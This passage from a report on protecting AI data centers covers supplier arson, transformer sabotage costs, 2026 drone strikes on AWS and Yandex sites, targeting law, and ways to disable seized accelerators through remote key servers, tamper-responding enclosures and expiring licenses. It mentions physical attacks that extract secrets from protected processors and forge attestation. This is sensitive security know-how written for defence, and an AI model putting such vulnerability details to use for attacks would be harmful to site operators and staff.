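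Guarding a site well can lead intruders to target another company instead, just as strengthening one door can lead them to try a weaker one. The campaign against a police training center near Atlanta shows how this happens, though it had nothing to do with AI. In March 2023, attackers burned construction machinery at the site while other protesters held a concert in the woods nearby. When protesters marched on the site again in November, they met at least 80 police vehicles and about 50 officers in riot gear, and did not get near it.

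Early the next morning, arsonists set fire to vehicles at a concrete company in a neighboring county. In an anonymous post, someone gloated that the yard was "completely unguarded" and listed the company's other locations. They hoped to make the contract cost more than it earned so that contractors would drop out. The company said it had no part in building the center. These details come from an opinion column in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2023) that is hostile to the campaign but quotes the post directly. Activists also published the addresses of the insurer's branches, and someone vandalized a construction executive's home.

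An AI company's suppliers are exposed in the same way. Many are small firms that can't afford night guards, but the owner can pay for them. At $8,000 a guard, covering three yards near the capital around the clock would cost $126,000 a year. The owner can also buy the parts that take longest to replace, store them at its own site, and warn suppliers whenever it raises its alert level.

These measures would not have helped a company that attackers targeted by mistake, so a second supplier for concrete, coolant or diesel is worth having, even if it charges more.

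### The $20,000 attack

The best-known claim about sabotage is that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could close a $2 billion data center for more than six months. It comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. The public version leaves out the method and the component, which makes sense for safety but means readers can't check the claim.

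The evidence is thinner than the figures suggest, because the headline claim combines two untested estimates. The researchers visited a data center in November 2024 with former special forces operators. One operator with experience of such attacks estimated that the strike would cost less than $20,000. When asked how long repairs would take, the site's security lead answered "A year? Six months at least." The report describes this vulnerability as "easily fixed", because simple, cheap additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack. It gives even less detail about a second kind of attack, on parts with multiyear waiting lists.

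Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that Harris and Harris also told TIME about a real attack on a component at a similar site. They said the attack would have closed the site for months had it succeeded, but they did not name the company or the component.

No expert seems to have publicly disputed the sabotage figures. OpenAI told TIME that claims about its security appeared outdated, but it was responding to allegations of model theft. Energy Department officials did challenge a similar claim about the power grid. Press reports in 2014 described a FERC study in which losing a few substations could black out the whole country. According to the Congressional Research Service, the officials concluded that the study relied on "highly unlikely assumptions".

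The public record supports part of the Gladstone claim. A few people can do millions of dollars of damage, as happened at Metcalf, and large transformers take many months to replace. But the record contains no case of a small, cheap attack closing a data center for months. The grid attacks above caused outages of a few days at most, because engineers could repair the damage or reroute power. A data center with one transformer and no spare doesn't have those options, so these cases don't refute the claim. It is plausible for a badly designed site, and owners can check their own sites for this weakness fairly cheaply. Harris and Harris suggest hiring people who have carried out such operations to review the design before construction starts.

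### What each defense buys

Suppose an attack destroys the only large transformer feeding the 20-megawatt site. The transformer stands in a utility substation outside the fence, and replacing it takes 12 months. The generators run for 48 hours, and then the site sits idle for the remaining 8,712 hours of the year. If the racks are worth $385 million, the middle of the earlier range, and lose their value over five years, each idle hour costs about $9,000.

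The costs in this table are illustrative. The wall has a sensor and a door rated for ten minutes. The substation's fence and yard match the earlier break-in example. Guards have an agreement with the utility and arrive in nine minutes. The patrol's cost covers 20 years.

| Defense | Cost | Hours gained per attack | Cost per hour gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, rated door and sensors | $1 million | 7,700 | $130 |
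| Spare transformer on the site | $3 million | 8,424 | $360 |
| Patrol shared with the utility | $0.4 million | 460 | $900 |
| Second power feed with its own transformer | $12 million | 8,712 | $1,400 |
| Gas power plant on the site | $30 million, plus gas | 8,712 | $3,400 |
| Five more days of diesel | $1 million | 120 | $8,300 |
| Sensors alone | $0.1 million | 0 | none gained |

Sensors alone gain nothing because the saboteur would finish long before the guards arrived. With the wall, the guards arrive in time in 98% of attacks and then win nine times out of ten, so the expected gain is 0.98 × 0.9 × 8,712, or about 7,700 hours. A patrol that spends five minutes at the substation every two hours has about a 5% chance of being there during an attack. It may be more useful for finding cut fences and broken cameras before an attack, which the table doesn't count.

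The spare takes an assumed two weeks to install, so the site still loses 288 hours after its fuel runs out. The spare is worth buying if the chance of losing the transformer during the spare's lifetime, including to ordinary faults, is more than about 4%. The wall protects only one transformer against one kind of attack. Attackers could still burn the cables elsewhere or fly drones over the wall.

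The ranking depends on the kind of outage. In a four-day blackout like Berlin's, neither a spare transformer nor a wall at the site helps. Extra diesel provides the two crucial days of power, as does a second feed from a part of the grid that still has power. At $1 a liter, diesel for this site costs about $5,400 an hour, which is less than the cost of leaving the racks idle.

On-site generation protects against both kinds of outage but depends on permits and fuel. SpaceX plans to run a proposed data center in Arizona on gas turbines until the local utility can supply 6 gigawatts. Reuters found that the company had failed to obtain federal air permits for more than 50 turbines powering its existing sites, and a civil rights group is suing, according to KJZZ's *Planned mega data center in Cochise County revealed as SpaceX's Colossus 3* (2026). A gas plant also needs a pipeline that someone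 else owns. Batteries need no fuel but run down quickly. A new grid battery in Mesa stores 1,000 megawatt-hours, according to T&D World's *SRP Brings 250-MW Battery Storage Project Online in Arizona*. That would run the invented site for 50 hours, but it could supply a quarter of a one-gigawatt site for only four.

The American Security Project describes a fully fault-tolerant design that duplicates the power, cooling and AI hardware. Here that would require at least another $320 million of racks, and few owners would pay that to protect a single site. The wall, the spare and the extra diesel together cost $5 million, less than 2% of the value of the racks. Even with them, after a successful attack on the transformer the owner would have to cover about a week with four fuel trucks a day or by failover.

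The plan's weakness is that roadblocks can stop the trucks. If the roads near the capital close for more than a few days in most years, the second feed is the better purchase, even though it costs four times as much as the spare.

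## Protecting a site against drones and missiles

Sensors and rated doors can stop a saboteur who climbs a substation fence, but not a drone that flies over it. The threat statement for the invented site near the capital made the host state responsible for stopping air attacks and the operator responsible only for limiting the damage. In 2026, owners in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia learned how much damage such attacks can do. Doug Madory of the security company Infoblox calls it the first year in which drone strikes on data centers became commonplace, according to Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів* (2026), a Scientific American article in Ukrainian translation.

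### The strikes of 2026

On March 1, a day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE. Another drone landed close enough to an AWS site in Bahrain to damage it. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from firefighting. According to The Stack, it did not mention drones until nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble, so customers had to decide what to do in the meantime without knowing that the sites were under attack.

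In April a second group of AWS data centers in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline. Repairs in the UAE were also slow, and 37 services there were still disrupted on April 30, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Most customers had moved by September 15, when AWS gave up on recovering customer data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

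Iran attacked Amazon in Bahrain again on July 21, and the United States has hit an Iranian data center, according to iDNES.cz's *Datová centra pod íránskou palbou*. The July 21 attack used cruise missiles, and Iranian state media claimed that it "destroyed" the site, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

Russia struck several data centers in Kyiv in September. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) lists De Novo, New-Telco and United DC and, at the end of the month, sites belonging to Vodafone and Omega Telecom. A strike on September 23 destroyed a data center used by the hosting company MiroHost. MiroHost's staff were in a shelter elsewhere, and the strike affected only about one customer in 20 because the company had reserved capacity abroad.

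In October, Ukraine responded by striking three sites of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Drones hit the Sasovo site on the night of October 8, Kaluga on October 9 and Vladimir on October 11. They then hit a Sberbank data center under construction at Balakovo and, by October 18, one owned by the social network VK. The sites hit that month held roughly 11% of Russia's data-center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

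In the latest reported strike, on December 2, Russian drones hit a data center in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The extent of the damage was unknown when CNews reported the strike.

### Statements, claims and satellite images

Yandex said that Sasovo and Vladimir had shut down completely and that Kaluga had lost several modules. A month later it said it had restored 97.16% of its cloud customers' data and that the other 2.84% was permanently lost. It blamed destroyed equipment and customers' lack of backups, according to Tatar-inform's *«Яндекс» не может восстановить почти 3% данных клиентов Cloud после атак БПЛА*. The company had a motive to play down its losses, but it also withdrew its 2026 revenue forecast, which it probably would not have done over minor damage.

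Yandex says that the supercomputers at two of the damaged sites survived intact and that it has moved them, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Російський "Яндекс" безповоротно втратив дані 3% клієнтів після атак дронів*, which cites Reuters. This statement is harder to check. The Insider reports that the Sasovo site held two of the three machines on which Yandex trains its AI models.

Satellite images support the accounts of heavy damage to the buildings. Airbus pictures of Sasovo from October 12 show a blackened roof with apparent holes and damage to about a third of the building, according to Obozrevatel's *Пробита крыша и следы пожара* (2026). At Vladimir, images show damage to at least half of the buildings, according to UNN's *Photos have emerged showing the aftermath of the strike* (2026). Satellite images can't show whether servers under an intact roof got wet, or whether anyone had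 already moved the servers under a burnt roof.

Official and military claims deserve the most caution. UA.News' *Satellite images have captured damage to Yandex's data center in Russia* reports that the governor of Ryazan Region, where Sasovo lies, said air defenses had shot down two drones and a fire had broken out on the roof of "one of the enterprises". He didn't name Yandex. The Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point said its FP-1 drones had disabled several modules at Kaluga, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Fire Point* (2026). That matches Yandex's account, but Fire Point was also advertising its product. Russia's defense ministry said the sites Russia attacked had military purposes, such as processing intelligence or supplying the army with internet access. CNews repeats these claims and cites no other evidence.

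### Why guards and duplicate sites did not help

Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stokel-Walker, says most of the industry's security standards are about limiting physical access. A drone can attack a site without physical access. If it flew at 180 kilometers an hour, or 50 meters a second, guards who take 540 seconds to respond would need an alarm while it was still 27 kilometers away, and they could do nothing useful when they arrived.

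A camera that spots a drone two kilometers away gives 40 seconds' warning if the drone flies at 50 meters per second, and about eight seconds for a cruise missile. That may be enough time for a technician to reach a reinforced room on the same floor, but not to save a training run. Useful warning has to come from the host state's air-raid system. Each air-raid alert should therefore trigger the same steps as a riot, with a small crew in the shelter and the machines under remote control.

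The buildings are also easy to hit. A conventional data center covers around 100,000 square feet (9,300 square meters), and AI sites can be much larger, according to Mint's *Decoded*. A hit on the power or cooling plant is enough to stop the site.

Cloud companies divide each region into zones so that customers who run in two of them can carry on if one fails. This protects better against accidents than against attacks. If each of three zones has a 1% chance a year of a long outage from a flood or a fault in the power plant, and the outages are independent, the chance of losing two in the same year is only about 1 in 3,400. But an army that wants to stop the region can choose to hit all three. AWS keeps the zones of a region within 100 kilometers of one another to let them copy data quickly, so drones with a range of several hundred kilometers that can reach one zone can usually reach the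 others.

The strikes in Bahrain damaged more than one zone, which AWS had not designed its duplicate services to survive, according to a company notice quoted in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. All three zones in the UAE were also affected.

Yandex's sites were farther apart, in three regions of Russia, but still within reach of the same drones. After the strike on Sasovo, Yandex told customers to move their work to its other zones. Within three nights, drones had hit two more of its sites. Distance between sites helps only if some are out of range, and laws that require data to stay in the country can rule that out, as The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare* (2026) points out.

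Yandex customers who had used its backup tools lost no data. The company has since turned backups on by default for new virtual machines and opened a zone at an undisclosed location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Right after the second strike, it also added a clause to its user agreement saying it isn't liable for outages caused by drones or shelling, as 1news.az's *Yandex lost some Cloud customer data after strikes* reports. Customers should assume that other providers will also disclaim liability for such outages.

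### What an owner may build

Passive protection limits damage without shooting anything down. An owner can usually install it without asking the army, but needs building permits, the fire authority's approval and, in a rented building, the landlord's consent.

**Concealment.** The Insider reports that Yandex blurred its four cloud data centers on its own maps, where an address search didn't identify them as data centers either. The date of the blurring isn't public. It can't have hidden much, because city records and a grid operator's announcement had already described the Kaluga site, and anyone can buy satellite pictures from other companies. A large site also gives off megawatts of heat, which thermal cameras can detect. Concealment works better for a small backup site that has never appeared in a press release, or for hiding which building on a campus holds the transformers. An owner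 may paint or cover a roof but may not put a red cross on it, because the law of war forbids misuse of that emblem.

**Nets and screens.** Russian data center operators have begun fitting anti-drone nets, according to The Insider's *Минцифры подготовило рекомендации для дата-центров по защите от беспилотников* (2026). A net can catch a small drone or set off its charge a few meters short of the roof. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the amount of explosive, so eight times as much explosive doubles that distance. A few meters may therefore be enough against a light drone, but not against a long-range one with a much heavier charge. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, suggests hanging nets or screens to block reconnaissance drones' view of the site. Nets have to leave room for fire engines and for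 airflow to the radiators.

**Walls around generators and chillers.** Walls protect best against near misses, such as the drone that landed near Amazon's site in Bahrain and damaged it, because they stop fragments flying sideways. They do little against a direct hit from above. They need gaps for air, and they should also stand between the machines so that one explosion doesn't destroy every generator. Even if no rack burns, a strike that wrecks the cooling can be expensive. If repairs take six months, the idle racks lose about a tenth of their value, assuming the five-year life used earlier. At the invented site that is nearly $40 million.

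**Compartments.** The site near the capital has 64 racks, which would fit in four halls of 16. If each hall has fire walls up to the roof and its own power and cooling, a hit on one should destroy about $96 million of racks instead of $385 million. Yandex lost several modules at Kaluga but not the whole site. This is only weak evidence that compartments limit damage, because Kaluga was also the largest of the three sites and nobody has published how many drones hit each.

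**Fire control without flooding.** Water did some of the damage at Amazon's sites. Ordinary sprinkler heads open one at a time as they heat up, but an explosion can break the pipes and soak everything below. A pre-action system keeps the pipes dry until a detector detects a fire, and shut-off valves for each hall keep the water out of the others. Gas can put out a fire without wetting anything, but only in a sealed room, so it is unreliable if the roof has a hole in it. Floor drains and waterproof covers for the racks in neighboring halls are cheap additions. The owner can't just switch off the sprinklers, because fire codes also protect staff and firefighters.

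**Building underground.** Earth and concrete overhead protect the halls from charges that would go straight through an ordinary roof. The radiators, air intakes and grid connection still have to reach the surface, where they need the same walls and spares as at any other site. An owner can't bury a finished building, so the decision has to come before construction. The UAE is considering underground and blast-resistant structures for a major AI project, and spreading the project over several sites. In Russia, the governor of Kemerovo Region proposed using worked-out open-pit mines, whose sides give some natural protection.

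### Russia's October recommendations

In October 2026, Russia's digital ministry approved the most detailed official guidance so far. It applies to all data centers, whether planned, under construction or running, and whoever owns them. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes* and iXBT's *Стратегические российские дата-центры предложили прятать под землёй* (2026) describe the main points, both relying on the newspaper Kommersant.

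| Category | What the loss of the site would disrupt | Recommended building |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Key state functions, for an hour or more | Underground or a bunker |
| K2 | Important regional or industry systems, for four hours or more | Permanent building above ground |
| K3 | The company itself, with no wider effect on the state | Ordinary building above ground |

The ministry also wants planners to consider the distance to borders, airfields, energy plants and transport hubs. Halls, cooling and power supply should survive a blast wave and flying fragments, and operators should make existing sites harder to see from the air. Operators are to work with the army, the National Guard and the emergency services through a joint situation center.

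These are recommendations, but owners have a strong reason to follow them, since the August decree lets the state take control of important facilities it considers badly protected. Experts expect the work to take six months to a year, according to CNews' *Власти выдали ЦОДам требования по защите от атак БПЛА* (2026). The categories are based on harm to the state, which may differ from harm to the owner, so a site that trains a company's best model could fall into K3 and get the weakest protection.

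### Who may jam or shoot down a drone

An owner is usually allowed to watch for drones with radar and cameras. But aviation law generally forbids jamming a drone's signals or shooting it down without official permission, as Stokel-Walker notes.

In the United States, the law treats a drone as an aircraft, so damaging one is a federal crime. The Communications Act also bans private use of jammers. Congress has exempted the departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security for certain missions and sites. In December 2025 it extended similar powers to state and local police who complete federal training. Private owners and their guards have no such exemption. Owners need legal advice even to detect drones, because federal agencies warn that equipment that intercepts a drone's communications may break wiretapping law.

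European Union rules govern where and how people may fly drones, but national law decides who may bring one down, and governments generally reserve this for police and soldiers. Jammers can't meet the EU's rules for radio equipment sold on the open market, and Britain also bans unauthorized jamming. Several European governments moved to widen official powers after drones disrupted airports in 2025. Late that year, Ukraine went further and began an experiment letting critical infrastructure companies form their own air-defense groups under military command. Before buying any equipment, an owner elsewhere should ask the host state who may stop drones there and record the answer in the custody agreement.

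Permission to jam drones wouldn't fully protect a site. A jammer cuts the link between a drone and its pilot or confuses its satellite navigation, but some newer drones send no control signals. Jamming can also disrupt aircraft, neighbors' phones and the satellite timing signals that many data centers use.

Interceptors, such as guns, missiles and other drones, can stop a drone that ignores jamming, but a large attack can overwhelm them. If each drone has a one-in-ten chance of getting through and the attacker sends ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets through. Falling wreckage can also start fires. Data centers also have to compete for this protection with refineries and desalination plants, which rank higher on governments' defense lists, according to The News International. Owners can ask the host government to include the site in its air-defense plan, but missiles beside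 a data center might make it look more like a military target.

### What protection must achieve to pay

In SIA's Russian press report *ЦОДы защитят от дронов* (2026), Roman Chustuzian, an investment director at the firm KAMA FLOW, says that shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections add 5 to 10% to the cost of a site, while a strike can destroy 87% of its value. Building underground adds 30 to 40%, according to press figures.

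Protection pays for itself if its cost is less than the loss multiplied by the reduction in the chance of that loss over the life of the site. The required reduction is therefore the extra cost divided by the 87% loss. Light protection, with an extra cost of 5% to 10%, must reduce the chance of loss by about 6 to 11 percentage points. Underground building must reduce it by about 34 to 46 points.

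The inputs are weak. Chustuzian gives no derivation for the 87%, and CNews reports the same 5 to 10% as a rise in the price of data-center services, which is a different quantity. The cost of digging also depends on the ground. The table below therefore tests other values. The middle column assumes that a hit destroys a third of the site's value, in line with the share of the Sasovo building that appears damaged in the images. The last column assumes that the extra cost applies only to the building, which for the invented site is an illustrative $200 million structure holding $385 million of racks.

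| Protection | Hit destroys 87% | Hit destroys a third | Hit destroys 87%, extra cost on the building only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 6–11 points | 15–30 points | 2–4 points |
| Underground | 34–46 points | 90 points to never | 12–16 points |

"Never" means that even complete protection would cost more than the expected loss. The last column matters most for AI because the racks cost more than the building, and a roof costs the same whether it covers old servers or new accelerators.

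The reduction can't be larger than the risk the site started with. If a Russian site has an 11% chance of being struck, light protection at 5% of cost would have to prevent about half of the losses to pay for itself. Protection at 10% of cost would not pay for itself even if it prevented all of them. Yandex faced a much higher risk. Ukraine hit three of its six data centers, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026). With a 50% risk, a bunker that prevented 70 to 90% of the losses would have paid for itself even in the first column. But nobody knew the risk was that high in September, and an owner in a calm country has no reason to assume it is.

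This calculation leaves out lost customers, lost data and deaths. Staff shelters shouldn't have to be justified by it. Insurance may not cover such losses, because insurers have become reluctant to take on some of these risks, according to Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh, quoted by iDNES.cz.

### When a data center is a lawful target

The main treaty rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. An attacker may strike an object only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The attacker must take precautions to spare civilians and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with that advantage. Ukraine, Russia, the UAE and Bahrain have joined the protocol. Iran and the United States signed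 but never ratified it, though its core rules bind every state as customary law.

Iran justifies its strikes by claiming that Amazon's cloud serves American military intelligence. Amazon has many contracts with the US government, and a civilian building can become a lawful target when an army uses it. *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش* (2026), from Iran's Mehr News Agency, accepts that military importance alone doesn't make every data center a target and lists the legal tests. It then declares Iran's strikes legitimate without applying those tests to any particular building.

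This is the weakest part of the argument. A contract with the Pentagon doesn't show that the work ran in Bahrain, and an attacker needs evidence about the site it hits. Military users can often move their work to another region quickly, which reduces the advantage of a strike. Banks and hospitals that must keep their data in the country may not be able to. The attacker's reply is that nobody outside can tell military work from civilian work. iDNES.cz quotes Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at the University of California, as saying that data centers can hold unlabeled military and commercial information side by side. But under the protocol, attackers must presume civilian use when they are in doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, so the lack of a label weakens the attacker's case.

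The US military considers it lawful to attack industries that sustain a war economically, which could include commercial AI, while the International Committee of the Red Cross and most other states want targets to have a closer link to the fighting. Lawyers also disagree about whether deleted data counts as damage to a civilian object. If it doesn't, the permanent loss of customers' records in Bahrain would carry less weight in judging whether a strike was excessive.

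The same tests apply to Ukraine and Russia. The protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so Ukraine could not lawfully strike Yandex's sites solely in retaliation for the strikes on Kyiv. It would need to show that the sites served the Russian military. Sberbank's unfinished site was not yet in use, so Ukraine would have to rely on the building's intended purpose. Russia would likewise need evidence for each site in Kyiv, and a hosting company with thousands of ordinary customers would be harder to justify as a target than a military network.

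An owner can choose which customers share a building, though not how an enemy will interpret these rules. The safest arrangement is to keep military work out of the civilian site, or in a separate building with its own power and network, and to require customers by contract to disclose such work. Technicians remain civilians even when they work in a lawful target, so the attacker has to count them when weighing the expected harm.

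## Making seized hardware useless

Unlike an army trying to destroy a data center with missiles, a captor usually wants the machines to keep working, so the owner has to make them unusable. How to do that depends on what the captor hopes to gain.

| Captor's gain | Countermeasure | What the captor may still get |
|---|---|---|
| A running service | Software that stops unless headquarters renews its approval | The service, until the approval runs out |
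| Weights on disks | Encryption, with the key in another country | Unreadable files |
| Weights in memory | Confidential computing, and cutting the power | The weights, if the machines are still on |
| Chips to use | An operating license that headquarters renews | The chips, until the license runs out |
| Chips to sell | Location checks, or an enclosure that disables the chip | Spare parts |

An owner can arrange the first three countermeasures today. Location checks are just starting, while operating licenses and self-disabling enclosures for accelerators are still mostly proposals.

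### Keys in another country

Encryption makes a file unreadable to anyone without the key, which is short enough to fit in a text message. To keep terabytes of model weights from a captor, operators then only need to withhold the key. This fails if the key is in the same building, because a captor who takes the disks will look for it.

The machines still need the key to do their work, and confidential computing provides a way to decide which machines get it. The term covers features of recent processors and accelerators that protect a program and its data even from whoever administers the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how these work on the accelerators NVIDIA sold before Vera Rubin. Combined with a key server abroad, the process would run like this:

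1. The owner encrypts the weights before sending them to the site, so the disks there hold only unreadable files.
2. When a machine starts, its processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The accelerator signs a report of its own. Together these reports are the machine's attestation.
3. A server in another country checks the signatures, compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software, and looks for the machine in the owner's inventory.
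4. If everything matches, the server sends the disk key in a form that only the protected program can open.
5. The program decrypts the weights into memory that the machine's operating system can't read. Traffic between the processor and the accelerators, and among the accelerators, stays encrypted.
6. When the power goes off, the memory loses both the key and the weights. The machine has to start again from step 2.

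After a seizure, staff abroad block the site's machines on the key server, so any machine that has been switched off can't load the model again. But a site that loses power and its connection at the same time can't restart either, even without an attack. A satellite link is enough as a backup because the messages to and from the key server are small.

Machines that were already running when the captor arrived have the key. Headquarters can order them to shut down, but the captor will probably cut the connection first. The owner can therefore write the software to request a new approval every hour and to stop if none arrives. A captor can't delete this timer, because the altered program would have a different fingerprint and would never receive the key. The timer does little harm at a site that answers queries from abroad, since the site can't serve those users during an outage anyway. Training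 can continue without a connection, so it needs a longer interval.

### What physical access changes

Chip makers designed confidential computing for customers who don't trust a cloud company's software or administrators. It is harder to protect a chip from someone who has seized it and has tools and weeks to work on it. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) reports that in 2025 researchers published two attacks that extracted secrets from protected server processors by attaching equipment to the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) notes that such attacks can cost less than $1,000 and that Intel and AMD had already said their protections don't cover them.

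A captor with the right skills might therefore read the weights out of a machine that is still running. On some processors, attackers can also steal the key that signs attestation reports. They could then forge a report and ask the server abroad to send the disk key to a machine with no protection. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on the host processor for part of their protection, as Thiergart and colleagues point out, so a weakness in that processor affects them too. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a fix, because that would require changing the processors themselves.

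Ordinary attestation shows that approved software is running on a genuine chip, but not whose building the chip is in. Sakurai proposes that the owner sign a certificate for each processor's unique number. The key server checks this certificate along with the usual report, which took about five milliseconds longer in tests. Rezabek and colleagues tie the report to evidence from the cloud company that houses the machine.

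Neither design is meant for a seized site. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own machines, and Rezabek and colleagues trust the cloud company because cheating would ruin its reputation, which would not deter a militia. But Sakurai's design does let an owner cancel its certificates without waiting for the chip maker. An owner that uses it should prepare a single command that cancels the certificates of every machine at a site.

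The 2025 attacks make custody more important, because a seized machine is safest if it was off before anyone reached it. In the earlier break-in example, intruders who had forced the building door needed another 200 seconds to get through the corridor and the hall door, which is long enough for someone to press a button that cuts power to the racks. The owner loses only the work done since the last checkpoint.

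### Enclosures that detect tampering

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes putting accelerators in secure enclosures so that AI developers can prove to others how they use their chips. The same enclosures would hinder anyone who seized the chips.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, which helps an owner who gets the site back decide which machines to trust. It does nothing against a captor who means to keep the chips, so the owner would also need a tamper-responding enclosure. A typical design has a fine conductive mesh in its walls. Cutting or drilling the mesh changes its electrical properties, and a circuit that measures them triggers the response. A battery keeps the circuit working when the power is off. The response can erase the secret keys or permanently disable the chip, for example with a surge from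 a charged capacitor.

Another option is to derive a secret key from the enclosure's distinctive electrical properties, so that opening the enclosure destroys the key. This needs no battery, but reading the key can take seconds, which may be too slow against some attacks unless the enclosure also has active sensors.

Manufacturers have used such enclosures for decades on small devices that store cryptographic keys. In April 2025 four products, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken them, although someone had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they find it hard to estimate the cost per device. That cost matters because a captor might have to repeat the work on each of the 4,608 accelerators at the invented site near the capital.

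Accelerators are harder to enclose than small key-storage devices. One chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so coolant or air has to pass through the enclosure without leaving an opening for tools. A sealed rack also couldn't be opened for repairs. If the site loses two of its 1,152 compute trays a day, as assumed earlier, a rack of 18 trays would have about 11 failures a year. Sealing each chip separately would waste less hardware, but it takes longer to design.

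Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the protection into new chips would take one to four years of design work, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in leading AI work. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, the change would be complete between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Adding enclosures to existing chips could be faster. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that researchers could probably design and test one version in under two years. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2% in ordinary times and 20% with strong backing from the top. On the invented site's $385 million of racks, those increases would be about $4 million to $8 million and $77 million.

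### Checking where a chip is

A location check times a chip's reply to a question from a server at a known place. The chip signs the reply with a built-in key. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within four milliseconds of the question being sent puts the chip no more than 600 kilometers from the server. Someone who seizes the chip can delay the reply to make it seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without stealing the key. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the method has worked in a demonstration on NVIDIA's H100.

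A captor who runs the chips where they were seized will pass a location check. The check becomes useful once the chips are moved, because the owner can learn that a stolen chip is in another country. If whoever buys the chip never connects it to the internet, the owner learns only that it has stopped responding.

American lawmakers want location checks mainly to stop smuggling to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but reports differ on whether the bill required such checks. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a press release from another House committee, describes mandatory location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the bill left out requirements for location tracking and remote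 shutdown to limit the burden on companies.

By November the Senate had included the act in its annual defense bill, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). In early December congressional leaders agreed to put it in the final version, which Congress had yet to pass. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland).

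The same week, NVIDIA announced that companies outside the US that rent out its accelerators must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for US government audits. NVIDIA and other companies had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Neither the bill, as reported, nor the software would stop a seized chip from working.

### Choosing the length of a license

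An operating license would make a seized accelerator useless. Petrie and Aarne suggest that manufacturers could change an accelerator's firmware, its built-in low-level software, so that the chip needs regular authorization to keep running. Similarly, coded locks prevent troops from arming a nuclear weapon without a code from higher command. Many chips run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so a captor couldn't simply install a version without the license requirement, although tampering with the chip can sometimes get around the signature check. The chip also needs a clock that a captor can't set back to extend the license.

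Suppose each license lasts 24 hours and headquarters renews it every few minutes. If headquarters stops renewing it at the moment of seizure, the captor can use the hardware for at most 24 hours. But if a cut cable breaks contact for 36 hours, the lawful owner's machines sit idle for the last 12.

Captor's use ≤ license period

Owner's idle time = outage − license period, or zero if the outage is shorter

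The right period depends on how long outages last and how much harm a captor could do in an hour. Suppose the invented site is training a model and loses contact four times a year for 8 hours, once a year for 36 hours, and once every four years for four days. The table uses the earlier cost of $9,000 per idle hour.

| License period | Owner's average idle time per year | Cost per year | Captor's maximum use |
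|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 60.5 hours | $545,000 | 6 hours |
| 24 hours | 30 hours | $270,000 | 24 hours |
| 72 hours | 6 hours | $54,000 | 72 hours |
| 168 hours | 0 | 0 | 168 hours |

If the chance of a seizure is 2% a year, lengthening the license from 24 hours to 72 saves $216,000 a year. It also gives a captor 48 more hours of use, or an average of 0.96 hours a year at that risk. The longer license is better unless each hour of the captor's use costs the owner more than $225,000. Going from 72 hours to a week is worthwhile if each hour costs the owner less than about $28,000.

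A week-long license is short enough if the captor only wants to rent out the chips. A week is 0.4% of the racks' assumed five-year life, so the captor gets almost none of the chips' value. A shorter license makes sense if the captor could do serious damage within days, for example by running the owner's model. Software approvals can address that danger without stopping every chip.

These periods start when headquarters stops renewing the license. A captor could keep the renewals coming by forcing staff to act normally, so renewal should depend on a check-in that staff can fail without the captor noticing. Headquarters might also switch to shorter licenses when unrest begins. The chip would then have to discard the longer license it already holds, or a captor could keep using it.

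### What the EP-3 crew failed to destroy

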